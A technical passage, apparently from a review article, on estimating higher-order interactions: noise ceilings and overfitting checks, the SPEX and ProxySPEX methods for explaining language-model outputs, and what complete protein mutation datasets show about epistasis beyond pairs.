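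With 16 components, keeping fitting error from inflating the residual by more than 10% would take about 1,500 combinations for a pairwise model and 7,700 for a third-order one. Measuring every combination takes 65,536 runs per prompt, as many as Ma and colleagues use across all 171 prompts. With ten components, measuring every combination takes only 1,024 runs per prompt and leaves no sampling error to correct.

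### Checking a reported fit

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample R² | The score rises with every added term | Score the model on held-out combinations |
| No noise ceiling | The report counts all unexplained variation as higher-order interaction | Repeat some measurements and estimate the noise |
| No synthetic control | Nobody has run a response of known order through the same analysis | Simulate one with the same sample size and noise |
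| Overfitting | Adding pairs makes held-out predictions worse | Measure more combinations or fit fewer terms |
| Significance mistaken for size | Many terms are significant but R² hardly moves | Report the variance share of each order |

In-sample R² can be high even when the data are random. Fitting 137 coefficients to 160 random numbers gives an average R² of 0.86, and fitting them to 256 gives 0.53. Held-out scores avoid this problem only if the tester has not also used the held-out combinations to choose the penalty, the interaction order or the components.

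The noise ceiling is the R² that a perfect model would reach. If two repeats of every measurement have a correlation of r, a perfect model can explain a fraction r of the variance in either repeat. Park and colleagues accepted datasets with r² above 0.9, so noise could account for up to about 5% of the variance in a single measurement, which is comparable to the 4% that their median pairwise model leaves unexplained. In a dataset on DNA that regulates gene activity, Otwinowski and Plotkin report an R² of 0.57 for a pairwise model and put noise at 10% to 24% of the variance. Of the 43% that the model leaves unexplained, that leaves 19% to 33% for higher orders and other shortcomings of the model. *Genotype to Phenotype Mapping and the Fitness Landscape of the E. coli* (Otwinowski and Nemenman, 2013) reports that single effects account for about two thirds of the explainable variance, a measure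 that already excludes noise.

A noise ceiling is also necessary for networks when the response is measured by sampling answers. Estimating a probability near 0.5 from 100 answers gives a standard error of 0.05. If the true probabilities vary across combinations with a standard deviation of 0.1, a fifth of the measured variance is noise, so the ceiling is an R² of 0.8 even for a perfect model.

A synthetic control tests the analysis on a response whose interactions are already known. Ma and colleagues recovered a residual of practically zero for an additive response. For pairwise responses built to have first-order residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, they recovered those values and found practically nothing beyond pairs. This is good evidence that their method does not produce spurious interactions, but a pairwise fit to a response that also contains triples is a harder test. Their third-order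 control left a pairwise residual of 0.066, but they list no target value for it. If the approximation above is right, a pairwise fit to 256 combinations from a control with a known third-order share of 2% should leave a residual of about 4.3%.

Ma and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment is an example of overfitting. They fitted models to 512 combinations of the 16 added directions, separately for each of 14 subjects with 100 questions. In five subjects the pairwise model had a larger held-out residual than the single-effects model, and in law the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93. The true gain from adding pairs cannot be negative, because a pairwise model can always set its pair terms to zero. A negative estimate does not mean that pair interactions are absent, because with 512 combinations they would have to account for about a quarter of the single-effects model's residual before the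 held-out error improved.

Statistical significance depends on how precisely a term is measured, so a very small contribution can be significant when the table is large. In the antibody dataset CR9114-H1, Dupic and his coauthors report fifth-order coefficients as large as 0.5, with an error of about 0.005. They calculate the error as σ/√(2¹¹), but for a fifth-order interaction among 16 components it should be σ/8, or about 0.03. The largest coefficients are still clearly real. But a fifth-order interaction of 0.5 has a Walsh coefficient of 0.5/32 and adds only 0.00024 to the variance, 1/256 of what a single component with an average effect of 0.5 adds.

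## Finding a few large interactions among very many

With 16 components, a few hundred runs are enough to fit every pair. A 500-word film review has 124,750 pairs of words and about 20.7 million triples, far too many to fit. If only a few interactions are large, a tester can search for those, whatever their order, and ignore the rest. The methods SPEX and ProxySPEX do this for language models.

### Few terms or low-order terms

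A response is sparse if a few terms carry almost all of its variation, and low-order if its large terms each involve few components. Kang and colleagues define the two properties separately, and neither implies the other. With 100 components in the ±1 coding, the product of ten of them is a single Walsh term of order ten. A pairwise model explains none of its variation, while a list of the 200 largest terms explains all of it. If instead the response is a sum in which every pair interacts equally, it has 4,950 terms of order two. A pairwise model then explains all of the variation, but the 200 largest terms explain only 4%.

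Sparsity also depends on the expansion. SPEX and ProxySPEX search for Walsh coefficients. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for reference-based terms, failed in practice because that expansion amplifies noise.

The number of large terms is more informative than their fraction. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX kept 82 terms on average, less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ of all possible terms. A model with every pair among 1,024 words would also fall below that fraction, even though it would have more than half a million terms.

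### How SPEX finds a coefficient

SPEX saves work by choosing carefully which combinations to run. Greene's three-component table can illustrate how. Suppose a tester runs only the four combinations in which x₃ = x₁x₂, namely 100, 010, 001 and 111. In these runs x₁ always equals x₂x₃, so averaging y·x₁ gives the sum c₁ + c₂₃. The eight coefficients fall into four such pairs, and the runs give only the sum of each pair.

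The tester then flips component 1 in all four runs and repeats the calculation with the original signs. Every coefficient that involves component 1 changes sign, and the others stay the same.

| Group | Sum before the flip | Sum after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ and c₁₂₃ | 97.75 | 98.50 |
| c₁ and c₂₃ | −16.25 | 16.00 |
| c₂ and c₁₃ | 2.75 | 12.50 |
| c₃ and c₁₂ | 1.75 | 2.00 |

The sum for c₁ and c₂₃ changes sign but hardly changes size, so the group contains one large coefficient, which must be c₁ because it involves component 1. The sum for c₂ and c₁₃ changes size, so both coefficients are large and the tester needs a different grouping to separate them. This example saves no runs, because the two batches of four make up the whole table.

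For a long text, SPEX replaces the rule x₃ = x₁x₂ with random rules. It starts with eight switches and sets each word's state to the product of a randomly chosen subset. The 256 possible switch settings give 256 masked versions of the text and sort the coefficients into 256 groups. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its group. Kang and colleagues use three independent groupings, which raises the chance that this happens in at least one of them to about 97%.

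To identify the members of an interaction, SPEX flips a chosen set of words in each extra batch. The sign of a group's sum then shows whether the large coefficient involves an odd or even number of the flipped words. For a text of 1,000 words, 55 such sets are enough to identify interactions of up to five words, while flipping one word at a time would need 1,000 extra batches.

The sets come from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code that adds check bits to a message so that a receiver can repair a limited number of wrong bits. In SPEX, the message would be a list of 1,000 bits with a 1 for each word in the interaction, and the 55 signs act as its check bits. The decoder doesn't have this list, so it starts from all zeros and treats each missing 1 as an error to repair.

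Kang and colleagues use a code that repairs up to five errors. The many small coefficients in a group can cause some signs to be misread, and decoding is guaranteed only if the number of words in the interaction plus the number of misread signs is at most five. This guarantee allows up to three misread signs for a pair and none for a five-word interaction. A second decoding method, which retries with the least certain signs reversed, can sometimes repair more errors. SPEX still finds pairs more easily than equally strong high-order interactions, so finding few high-order interactions is weak evidence that few exist.

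Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient's contribution from the group containing it in each of the three groupings. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, so SPEX repeats the decoding until it finds no new coefficients.

For 1,000 words, the whole procedure takes 43,008 runs, which can all be chosen in advance and done in parallel. A regression with a term for every set of up to five words would have about 8.3 trillion terms. When there are few enough terms to list, Kang and colleagues suggest fitting the Walsh terms directly with the lasso. They found that this usually predicts better than penalized fits in the 0/1 coding.

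### How far pairs go by themselves

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A DistilBERT model rated film reviews, and Llama-3.2 3B answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, and from DROP, which require steps such as counting or adding. The components were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks. The table gives the average R² on random masks for SPEX and for ridge regressions that include terms up to each order.

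| Task and number of components | Single effects | With pairs | With triples | With fourth order | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | | | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | | | 0.57 |
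| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 |

The complete tables for inputs of 8 to 15 components have 256 to 32,768 combinations, and the models were fitted to at least 16,128 masks. The R² values in those rows are therefore close to the true variance shares. In the short reviews, single effects account for about 84% of the variation, pairs for 12% and everything else for 4%. In the short HotpotQA questions, pairs account for about 25% and higher orders for about 37%. Part of that 37% may come from the output scale, because the response is the model's loss on its original answer.

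On the longer HotpotQA inputs, the pairwise model does about as well as SPEX. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX does slightly better than a pairwise model and uses about 150 terms instead of 529 to 2,017.

For inputs of 64 or more components, SPEX explains more than a model with only single effects. Its R² is 0.87 against 0.66 for reviews of 64 to 127 words, and 0.71 against 0.59 for the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues did not fit pairwise models to inputs this long, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain would come from pairs alone. On DROP, SPEX's R² does not exceed 0.67 at any length. Either much of the variation is spread over many small terms, or SPEX missed some large ones.

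In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than those from two methods that list every triple. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations only list the sentences and don't show how they combine. The score has the same limitation, because an "interaction" consisting of one marked sentence gets the maximum score.

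### ProxySPEX: fitting trees first

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* reduces the number of runs by first training a substitute for the network that takes little compute to run. It masks random sets of components, runs the network on each masked input, and fits boosted decision trees to the results. A decision tree splits the data by whether one component is masked, splits each part again, and predicts one number for each final part. Boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

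The trees' Walsh coefficients can be calculated exactly, starting from the final parts and working back. If a split on component i leads to the expansion A when the component is off and B when it is on, the expansion at that split is

(A + B)/2 + xᵢ(B − A)/2

For example, suppose a tree predicts 4 when components 1 and 2 are both on and 0 otherwise. If it splits first on component 1, the branch where component 1 is on has the expansion 2 + 2x₂, and the other branch is 0. Combining them gives 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. ProxySPEX adds the expansions of all the trees, keeps the largest coefficients, and refits them to the data if that improves cross-validation.

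Butler and colleagues compared it with SPEX and with a lasso model of single effects in four settings.

| Task | Model | Components | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | Logit for "positive" |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 | 64–128 sentences | Perplexity of the original answer |
| DROP | Llama 3 | 256–512 words | Perplexity of the original answer |
| Image captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words | Contrastive loss |

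(The main text gives 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question tasks, and the appendix gives a 3-billion-parameter one.)

The number of masks was αn log₂ n for n components, with α between 2 and 8. For the reviews, this is about 4,100 to 9,200 masks at α = 2 and 16,400 to 36,900 at α = 8. ProxySPEX's predictions for held-out masks were about 15% to 25% better than the single-effects model's, and the gap grew with the number of masks. On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

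About 200 coefficients predicted as well as the full set extracted from the trees. Every review has more words than that, so many words do not need an effect of their own. This is good evidence that the part of the response the trees capture is sparse. However, the 15% to 25% gain comes from interactions of all orders, and Butler and colleagues do not report a pairs-only model for these inputs.

### When a large interaction has no smaller ones beneath it

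ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it relies on hierarchy, the tendency of a large interaction to come with large interactions among its subsets. To measure hierarchy, *ProxySPEX* takes the sets with the k largest coefficients and scores each one by the fraction of the subsets made by removing one member that are also in the top k. It then averages the scores. For example, if the top k contains the constant, the single effects of 1 and 2, and the pair of 1 and 3, the pair scores 1/2 because the single effect of 3 is missing. The other three score 1, so the average is 7/8.

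Butler and colleagues computed this average for 20 inputs from the review and caption tasks, after running SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. The average was above 80% for every k they tried. In nearly all cases, a large interaction could also be built up one member at a time with every intermediate set in the top k. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be present, gave lower values that fell somewhat as k grew.

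The 80% average overstates the score for interactions, because every single effect scores 100% as long as the constant is in the list. If half of the top terms are single effects or the constant, the interactions average only 60%. SPEX also finds low-order terms more easily than high-order ones, so its list may look more hierarchical than the network is.

Hierarchy among Walsh coefficients also does not show that a network builds large interactions from smaller ones. If a feature is active only when three components are all on, its Walsh coefficients are equally large at every order, even though no single component or pair has any effect when the rest are off.

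A pure three-way parity, such as a response of x₁x₂x₃ in a test with 100 components, has no hierarchy. Splitting the data on any one component leaves an average of zero on both sides, so the split brings no improvement. Chance differences in the sample then determine which component the tree uses. Even if the tree happens to split on component 1 first, splitting next on component 2 or 3 brings no improvement. The effect appears only when the tree splits on the third right component after using the other two. If the first two splits along a path are effectively random, the chance that both are right is 3/100 × 2/99, or 1 in 1,650.

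SPEX does not have this difficulty. The parity is a single large coefficient, so it is alone in its group, and because it has only three members, SPEX can still identify it when two signs are misread. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly in simulations with ten random five-way parities and no lower-order terms. The same trees did much better than the alternatives when every subset of the inputs in each parity also had an effect.

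Language can come close to parity. The background section's invented scores for "never fails" have Walsh coefficients of 0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair, so the pair accounts for 90% of the variation. A tree can still find this pair by splitting on "never" first. With a third negation, the lower-order effects that guide the tree could be even weaker.

A synthetic control can reveal this weakness without running the network again. The tester adds a known product of three components, scaled to 5% of the variance, to the recorded responses and repeats the fit. If the search does not recover the added product, the original list may be missing real interactions of the same kind.

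*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection, that ProxySPEX reports the trees' interactions rather than the network's. Its method, ProxySHAP, estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them as a correction. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a leading regression method.

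But the correction works best for low orders. For Shapley interactions of order k among n components, the bound on the correction's variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 100 components, keeping that bound small takes well over 100 runs for pairs and well over 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 components. With larger inputs, a tester can often correct the pairs but has to rely on the trees alone for higher orders.

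### Attention heads and training images

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues removed random sets of attention heads from Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They did this separately for three groups of three layers, each with 96 heads, using 5,000 runs per group. A pairwise model of 96 heads has 4,657 coefficients, so by the approximation in the previous section, an ordinary least-squares fit would have inflated the error about 15-fold.

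They then used the fitted models to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned networks on the remaining 111 questions. In all three groups of layers and at every pruning level tested, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than either the heads chosen with a single-effects model or the best of 5,000 random sets. This is better evidence that the interactions matter than a higher R² would be, because the pruned networks were tested on new questions. It does not show whether a model limited to single effects and pairs would have picked out equally good heads.

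The test may have created some of the interactions between heads in the same layer. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied the output of each remaining head by 32 divided by the number of heads kept in its layer. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer were kept, even if the heads did not otherwise interact. The threshold in the accuracy measure may have created other interactions.

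To find interactions between training images, they used 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images. For each of 60 test images, the response was the score of the correct class minus the highest score of a wrong class. There are about 1.25 billion possible pairs of training images. The strongest redundant pairs were near-duplicates that resembled the test image, while synergistic pairs contributed complementary features.

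These labels need some caution. Butler and colleagues converted the results to reference-based terms, which describe how two images interact when no other training images are present. This is a large extrapolation, because every network they had was trained on about 25,000 images. In one case, the method labelled two redundant pictures of birds as synergistic, an error they attribute to strong higher-order interactions.

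### A theorem about sparse interactions

SPEX and ProxySPEX assume sparsity. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, try to explain why trained networks should have it. They use reference-based terms measured from the fully masked input, and the response is the log-odds of the correct answer. Let ū(m) be the average response with m inputs visible, minus the response with none visible. The theorem has three conditions:

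1. No interaction involves more than M inputs, for some M smaller than n.
2. ū(m) never falls as m rises, so on average the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
3. Confidence does not drop too sharply under masking. For some constant p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

Under these conditions, the number of interactions of order k with size at least τ grows no faster than

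n^(p+δ) / (τ|η|)

Here δ is a correction that depends on how the totals for different orders combine. The number η is the sum of all order-k interactions divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is near zero when positive and negative interactions almost cancel. With n = 1,000 and p = 1.2, nᵖ is about 4,000, while there are 499,500 pairs and more than 8 trillion sets of five. So unless η is tiny, the theorem rules out far more at high orders than among pairs.

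To test the conditions, Ren and colleagues chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and ran three language models.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet condition 2 | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Large interactions, condition 2 met | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Large interactions, condition 2 not met | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

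An interaction counts as large here if it is at least 5% as strong as the strongest one for that sentence. There are 1,024 possible terms, so the networks are sparse by this measure, even for sentences that the theorem does not cover. But many terms below the threshold could still add up to a large effect, and the counts do not measure their combined contribution to the variance.

In this test, M was set to 9, so Condition 1 excludes only the single ten-word interaction. The theorem assumes that very high-order interactions are absent, so it cannot be evidence that they are. It also does not imply that pairwise interactions are enough.

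Ren and colleagues list several cases where interactions are not sparse, including random noise, parity, periodic functions and an OR among many inputs. They argue that an OR, such as any of several blue patches indicating sky, can be treated as one concept. But the OR case matters for networks with backup components, like the three in the earlier example. With ten backups, the expansion has 1,023 terms of equal size when it starts from the all-off state, but only one term when it starts from the all-on state.

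Later work therefore separates the response into one part for AND interactions and another for OR interactions, choosing the split that makes the terms sparsest. The decomposition is then no longer unique. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) show in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that one simple function of five inputs can be written with three ANDs and an OR, or with six ANDs. They also ran the search twice on the same BERT model and sentence from different starting points, and the two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%.

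One proposal is to keep only the interactions shared by several networks trained on the same task. This makes sense for finding general patterns, but it could discard a real interaction that only the network under test has. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes a further adjustment in this line of work, learning a small noise term and removing it before calculating the interactions, because noise affects high-order interactions most. A tester who does this should report how much of the response was removed, since some of it could be real signal.

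### Sparse and dense proteins

Interactions in proteins can also be sparse. Park and colleagues fitted models with a sigmoid and terms up to third order to their 20 datasets, then ranked the terms by how much variance they explained. The datasets have up to 160,000 possible terms, but between 6 and 44 were enough for 90% accuracy in every dataset except GB1, whose sites researchers had chosen because they interact strongly.

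But sparsity alone did not make those terms easy to find. In the larger datasets, random samples had to include a median of 5% of all variants, mainly because of detection floors (see the previous section). The SPEX tests seldom have this problem because masking text usually changes a logit or a loss by a measurable amount.

Park and colleagues predict from the trend across their datasets that a protein with 100 variable sites and two options at each would need about 10,000 terms for 90% accuracy. That is a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰ possible terms, but about twice as many as the 5,050 single effects and pairs. Either many of the important terms would involve three or more sites, or the trend does not extend to proteins with that many variable sites.

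A protein's interactions can also be low-order without being sparse. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied a reconstructed ancestor of the steroid hormone receptors, which switch genes on by binding to DNA. They analysed all 160,000 combinations of the 20 amino acids at four sites, each tested on two DNA sequences. In their model, interactions among three sites accounted for only 2% of the variance in the underlying score. But explaining 99% of that variance took more than 7,000 of the model's roughly 69,000 terms, including all the effects of single amino acids and over 80% of the pairwise interactions. Every amino acid at every site took part in at least 60 pairwise interactions.

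Most of these effects are small. The median single effect is 3% of the score needed for strong activation, and the median pairwise effect is 2%. A search for a few dozen large interactions would miss much of this structure, while a complete pairwise model would capture nearly all of it.

Differences in method partly explain the contrast with the other proteins. Park and colleagues counted the terms needed for 90% accuracy and used a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, whereas Metzger and colleagues counted the terms needed for 99% and used a ridge penalty, which spreads effects over many coefficients. The higher threshold also adds many tiny third-order terms to the count. About 3,200 of the 7,000 terms are third-order (5% of all third-order terms), although third-order interactions explain almost none of the variance.

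## What complete protein experiments show beyond pairs

For many proteins, researchers have measured all or most combinations of a chosen set of mutations, so they can fit a pairwise model to each dataset and see how much it leaves unexplained. They disagree about what the results mean, sometimes even about the same dataset.

### Twenty datasets under one analysis

For their reanalysis, Park and colleagues looked for experiments designed to cover every combination of a set of amino acids. They required measurements for at least 40% of the combinations and an r² above 0.9 between repeats. Of the many datasets with fewer than 100 variants, they included only three, all from proteins in which earlier studies had reported higher-order epistasis. The 20 datasets they used have between 32 and 160,000 possible variants, with 3 to 16 varied sites and 2 to 20 amino acids per site.

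They fitted models of increasing order to each dataset, always with the sigmoid described earlier, and scored them on held-out data.

| Terms in the model | Median held-out R² | Spread across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.91 | at most 0.97, above 0.75 in all but four |
| Singles and pairs | 0.96 | never below 0.92 |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 0.98 | triples add 0.02 in the median dataset, 0.04 at most |

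Park and colleagues also looked for variants for which the pairwise model's prediction was off by more than 20% of the range of responses. Six datasets had none. In the others, these variants made up between 0.02% and 2% of the total, and measurement noise may explain some of them. The researchers conclude that higher-order interactions exist but are weak and affect very few variants.

The 20 datasets come from only 13 sets of variants, because researchers tested some sets against several binding partners. Eight of the 20 measure how well one of three antibodies binds an influenza protein. For the three smallest datasets, the held-out data are repeat measurements of the same variants, so the score does not test predictions for new ones. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, released a much larger collection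 of 155 complete tables for DNA, RNA and proteins, with 2.2 million sequences in all. Repeating the analysis on its protein tables would be a stronger test.

Whether a gain of 0.02 is small depends on the comparison. Going by the medians, triples explain about 2% of all the variation, but pairs and triples together explain only about 7%. Triples therefore supply more than a quarter of what interactions contribute. (This is rough, because medians from different models need not subtract exactly.)

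### Many interactions, little variance

One of the 20 datasets had already been the subject of a study with a different emphasis. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations that separate two forms of a fluorescent protein. They reported many high-order interactions. In the same data, Park and colleagues attribute 57% of the variance to single effects and 38% to pairs, which leaves 5% for higher orders, noise and any misfit of the curve. (They label the protein as the jellyfish GFP, but the data they cite come from a sea anemone.)

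The two results are compatible because one study counts interactions and the other adds up the variance they explain. In a table this large, even a tiny interaction can be statistically significant. Park and colleagues themselves list this study among those in which higher-order interactions explain less than 10% of the variance.

The pair interactions in this protein are concentrated in five sites packed around the chromophore, the part that produces the colour. Nine of the ten possible pairs among these sites interact, four of them strongly. In their most favourable combination, these four interactions multiply the odds of the fluorescent state by about 2,400. Single effects and pairs among the five sites explain 86% of the variance, although a tester who saw five parts in close contact might expect an important five-way interaction.

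The distinction between the number of interactions and the variance they explain is also central to *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a reply by Dupic, Phillips and Desai, who argue that variance explained is only one measure of importance. Their main example is the antibody dataset CR9114-H1, with 65,536 variants. They fitted models of each order to 80% of the variants and tested them on the rest, and the fifth-order model predicted best. Some of its fifth-order interactions reach 0.5, well above the corrected error of about 0.03.

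This is good evidence that fifth-order interactions exist on the scale used, but weaker evidence that they are important, because cross-validation picks the model with the highest score, however small the margin. With more than 13,000 held-out variants, even a very small difference in score can be reliable.

In *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) answer that terms that look large but explain little variance are an artefact of fitting reference-based terms by regression. They simulated a protein with five sites, three options per site, no fifth-order interactions and a little noise. When they fitted a complete model in the 0/1 coding, the estimated fifth-order terms were larger than all the lower-order ones.

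That warning applies to complete models, whose 0/1 coefficients are as noisy as plain subtraction, but it doesn't fit CR9114-H1 well. The CR9114-H1 model stops at order five out of 16, so with a complete table its fifth-order coefficients are averages over the 2,048 states of the other 11 sites. Averaging makes their error about 45 times smaller than that of subtraction from a single starting state, so noise is unlikely to explain an interaction of 0.5. A curved measurement scale could explain part of it, although Dupic's group found that straightening the curve changed the best order by at most one.

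In the published version of the reanalysis, Park and colleagues answer some of the criticism by adding a discussion of how regression distorts reference-based terms. They don't dispute that the two codings give the same predictions. For the 12 datasets with two options per site, they computed Fourier coefficients and then converted them. Both sides therefore agree on how well a least-squares pairwise model predicts, but disagree about what its accuracy implies.

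In the published version of their paper, Park and colleagues added a point missing from the preprint: a simple overall pattern doesn't mean that epistasis has no effect on evolution, since a moderate amount of pairwise epistasis could make a protein's evolution depend heavily on its history. They thus concede that explained variance doesn't settle how much epistasis affects evolution. But their point covers only pairwise epistasis, and the paper doesn't test whether the small higher-order terms change which evolutionary paths are open.

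### How a small term can close a route

Evolution usually changes a protein one mutation at a time, and selection tends to remove mutations that make the protein worse. Whether evolution is likely to follow a route therefore depends on whether each step improves or worsens the protein, and a model can have a high R² but still get some of these directions wrong. In this invented example, a higher response is better, and the pairwise model is the best least-squares fit.

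| Mutations present | Response | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| A | 12 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| A, B | 20 | 21 |
| A, C | 11 | 12 |
| B, C | 11 | 12 |
| A, B, C | 23 | 22 |

The pairwise model explains 98% of the variance, and its predictions are never off by more than 1. It predicts that C always raises the response by 1, so all six orders in which the mutations could arise look open. In fact, C lowers the response from 12 to 11 when exactly one of A and B is present, which closes the two routes in which C comes second. The three-way interaction accounts for only 2% of the variance, but it can reverse the effect of C because that effect is small.

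Higher orders also count for more in single steps than in the variance as a whole. If Vₖ is the variance that belongs to order k, and there are n components with two states each, the average squared effect of switching one component is

(4/n) × (V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + 4V₄ + …)

A third-order term counts three times toward the average squared step because switching any of its three members changes it. If single effects account for 91% of the variance, pairs for 5%, triples for 2% and fourth-order interactions for 2%, then the interactions beyond pairs account for only 4% of the variance but about 12% of the average squared step.

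Mistakes also accumulate along a route. If a model predicts the direction of 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every step right in only 44% of 16-mutation routes.

Dupic and his coauthors make the argument about routes with a simulation of 12 sites, in which the third-order terms have the same total size as the single effects. There are 220 triples and 12 single effects, so each third-order term is on average about 1/18 as large as a single effect. Variance depends on squares, so many small terms explain much less of it than a few large ones with the same total. The small gain in R² from adding triples therefore follows largely from the design of the simulation. Dupic and his coauthors say that such terms would certainly have a dramatic effect on the open routes, but they don't count those routes in either the simulation or CR9114-H1.

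The closest thing to a direct test is the antibiotic-resistance enzyme from the background section, which is also one of the 20 datasets. Weinreich and colleagues found that each added order of interaction closed about as many of the enzyme's routes as the one before. Yet the pairwise model of Park and colleagues has an R² of at least 0.92 on these data. The comparison is only suggestive because the dataset has just 32 variants, Weinreich and colleagues did not allow for measurement error, and Park and colleagues did not count the routes that their model leaves open.

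Interactions between mutations can create evolutionary paths as well as block them. In the transcription-factor study by Metzger and colleagues, pairwise interactions greatly increased the number of single mutations that could switch the protein from one DNA target to another.

### One protein, two responses

In that study, Metzger and colleagues tested every variant on two DNA sequences. Their model gives each amino acid, pair and triple one effect on binding in general and another on the preference for one DNA sequence over the other. Across both kinds of effect, single amino acids account for more than half of the variance and triples for only 2%. But the balance depends on the response, since single amino acids mainly determine binding in general, while pairs explain most of the preference.

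Subtraction can produce this pattern. If a mutation raises binding to both sequences by 5, the difference in binding doesn't change. An interaction that changes binding to only one sequence by 1 also changes the difference by 1. Two responses can therefore both be nearly additive while the difference between them consists mostly of interactions. The same can happen with a logit difference in a network, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels.

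The 2% for triples should be interpreted with some care. The raw fluorescence readings were not very reproducible, so Metzger and colleagues classified each protein–DNA combination as inactive, weak or strong, and modelled the category. Their model predicts the category correctly 99.5% of the time, but always predicting "inactive" would be right nearly 99% of the time, because only about 4,500 of the 320,000 combinations are active. The model scores 0.86 on a measure comparable to R².

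The 2% is a share of the variance in an underlying score that the model infers, and most of that variance is among combinations that the experiment could not tell apart. Metzger and colleagues also left out fourth-order interactions because, with four sites, each would be estimated from a single variant and could not be separated from noise. The data show no sign of large three-way interactions, but they don't measure the higher-order share as precisely as the 2% figure suggests.

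### Longer proteins and distant variants

Complete tables are possible only for a few sites, or for more sites with few options at each. A longer stretch of protein has many more groups of three or more sites that could interact. To study longer stretches, Sethi and Zou built the epistatic transformer, a neural network that limits the order of the interactions it can represent, in *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*.

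An ordinary transformer mixes interactions of all orders, because its softmax, normalization and feedforward layers are nonlinear. Sethi and Zou removed all of these from the hidden layers, leaving only multiplication and addition. Each site starts as a list of numbers that depends only on its own amino acid. The first attention layer multiplies numbers from one site by numbers from another, so its results can depend on two sites. The second layer multiplies numbers that can each already depend on two sites, so its results can depend on four. A third layer raises the limit to eight.

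Attention also multiplies by a third quantity, the value, which would normally come from the previous layer and raise the order further. Sethi and Zou used the original amino acid numbers as the value instead, which keeps the limits at two, four and eight. A sigmoid then converts the total into the response.

They tested the method on a simulated protein with 13 sites, where single effects and pairs accounted for 30% of the variance, orders three and four for another 40%, and orders five to eight for the rest. Models with one, two and three layers, trained on 90% of the possible combinations, had held-out R² values slightly below the true cumulative totals of 30%, 70% and 100%. The method can therefore recover high-order interactions when data are available for nearly all the combinations.

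Sethi and Zou then applied it to ten experimental datasets, with mutations at tens of sites or along a whole protein. The effects of single mutations, added together and passed through a sigmoid, explained more than 55% of the variance in every dataset and up to about 90% in several. Interactions among three or more sites helped most in predicting the abundance of GRB2-SH3, a small protein domain with 34 varied sites. They explained 15% of the total variance there, nearly two thirds of what all interactions explained. In a virus shell protein and two fluorescent proteins, these higher-order interactions accounted for between a fifth and a third of the variance explained by all interactions.

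That range includes the rough figure of more than a quarter derived from Park and colleagues' medians. One study compares higher orders with the total variance and the other with the interaction variance, which partly explains why their results seem further apart than they are. But GRB2-SH3 is a real exception, because no dataset in the earlier reanalysis gained more than 0.04 from triples.

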